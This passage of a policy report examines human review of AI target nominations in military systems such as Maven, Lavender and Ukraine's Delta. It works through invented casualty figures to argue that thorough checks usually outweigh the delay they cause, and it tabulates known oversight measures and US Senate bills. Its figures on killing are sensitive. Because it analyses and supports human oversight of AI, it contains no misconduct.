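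Suppose a suspected junior fighter is at home. The nomination has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a check would reveal half of such mistakes, and a wrong strike would kill four people. The check would therefore prevent 0.2 deaths on average. If a real fighter has a 5 per cent chance of escaping during the check and would go on to kill one person, the delay would lead to about 0.05 deaths, so the check is worth making. Now suppose the target is a launcher preparing to fire. The nomination has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, a check would again reveal half of such mistakes, and a wrong strike would kill two people. A real launcher has a 40 per cent chance of firing during the check and killing five. The delay would lead to 1.9 deaths on average, far more than the 0.05 the check would prevent.

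These numbers are invented, and a commander who wanted to attack could choose numbers that favoured attacking. The law also requires feasible checks, so this calculation could not excuse skipping one. But it shows why the argument that launchers may escape does not justify hurried review of buildings that will still be there tomorrow.

More checking also doesn't have to cause more delay if more people do it. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a cell that once had more than 2,000. If an army kept 200 people to review 1,000 targets a day, each working eight hours, every target could get 96 minutes of review. Experienced reviewers are scarce, so the army might not find 200 good ones. But if it uses all the saved labour to produce more targets or cut staff, it is choosing not to use any for checking.

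### Measures that armed forces are known to use

Some of these measures already exist in one form or another, although the reports vary in quality.

| Measure | Reported use | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Higher approval for costlier strikes | US rules on estimated civilian harm | Assumes the target is correctly identified |
| More than one source | Israeli rule before the war in Gaza | Army reportedly relaxed it at the start of the war |
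| Software that questions the target | Function added to Maven after the Minab strike | No published error rates |
| Records for later audit | Maven's data labels and the object histories in Ukraine's Delta | No public audit of how reviewers used them |
| Independent check of results | Ukraine's video verification of claimed hits | Happens after the attack |

Public accounts of Lavender, Maven and Delta do not mention seeded errors, a limit on nominations per reviewer, or hiding the software's answer until the reviewer has judged the evidence. Armed forces may use these methods in secret or in training. The United States seems unlikely to accept a fixed limit soon. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in March 2026, its delegates again declined fixed thresholds for human control that could constrain operations, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Just Security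 also says that the US military tends to resist restrictions on the pace or scale of its operations.

Two Senate proposals come closer to measuring review. Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that certain AI systems make no more errors than trained human operators before officials could waive its ban on autonomous lethal force. Adam Schiff's would require tests of how people and machines work together in realistic settings with civilians present. A seeded test would fit into Schiff's proposal, though the bill doesn't appear to require one. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but the Senate had not yet begun debating its version.
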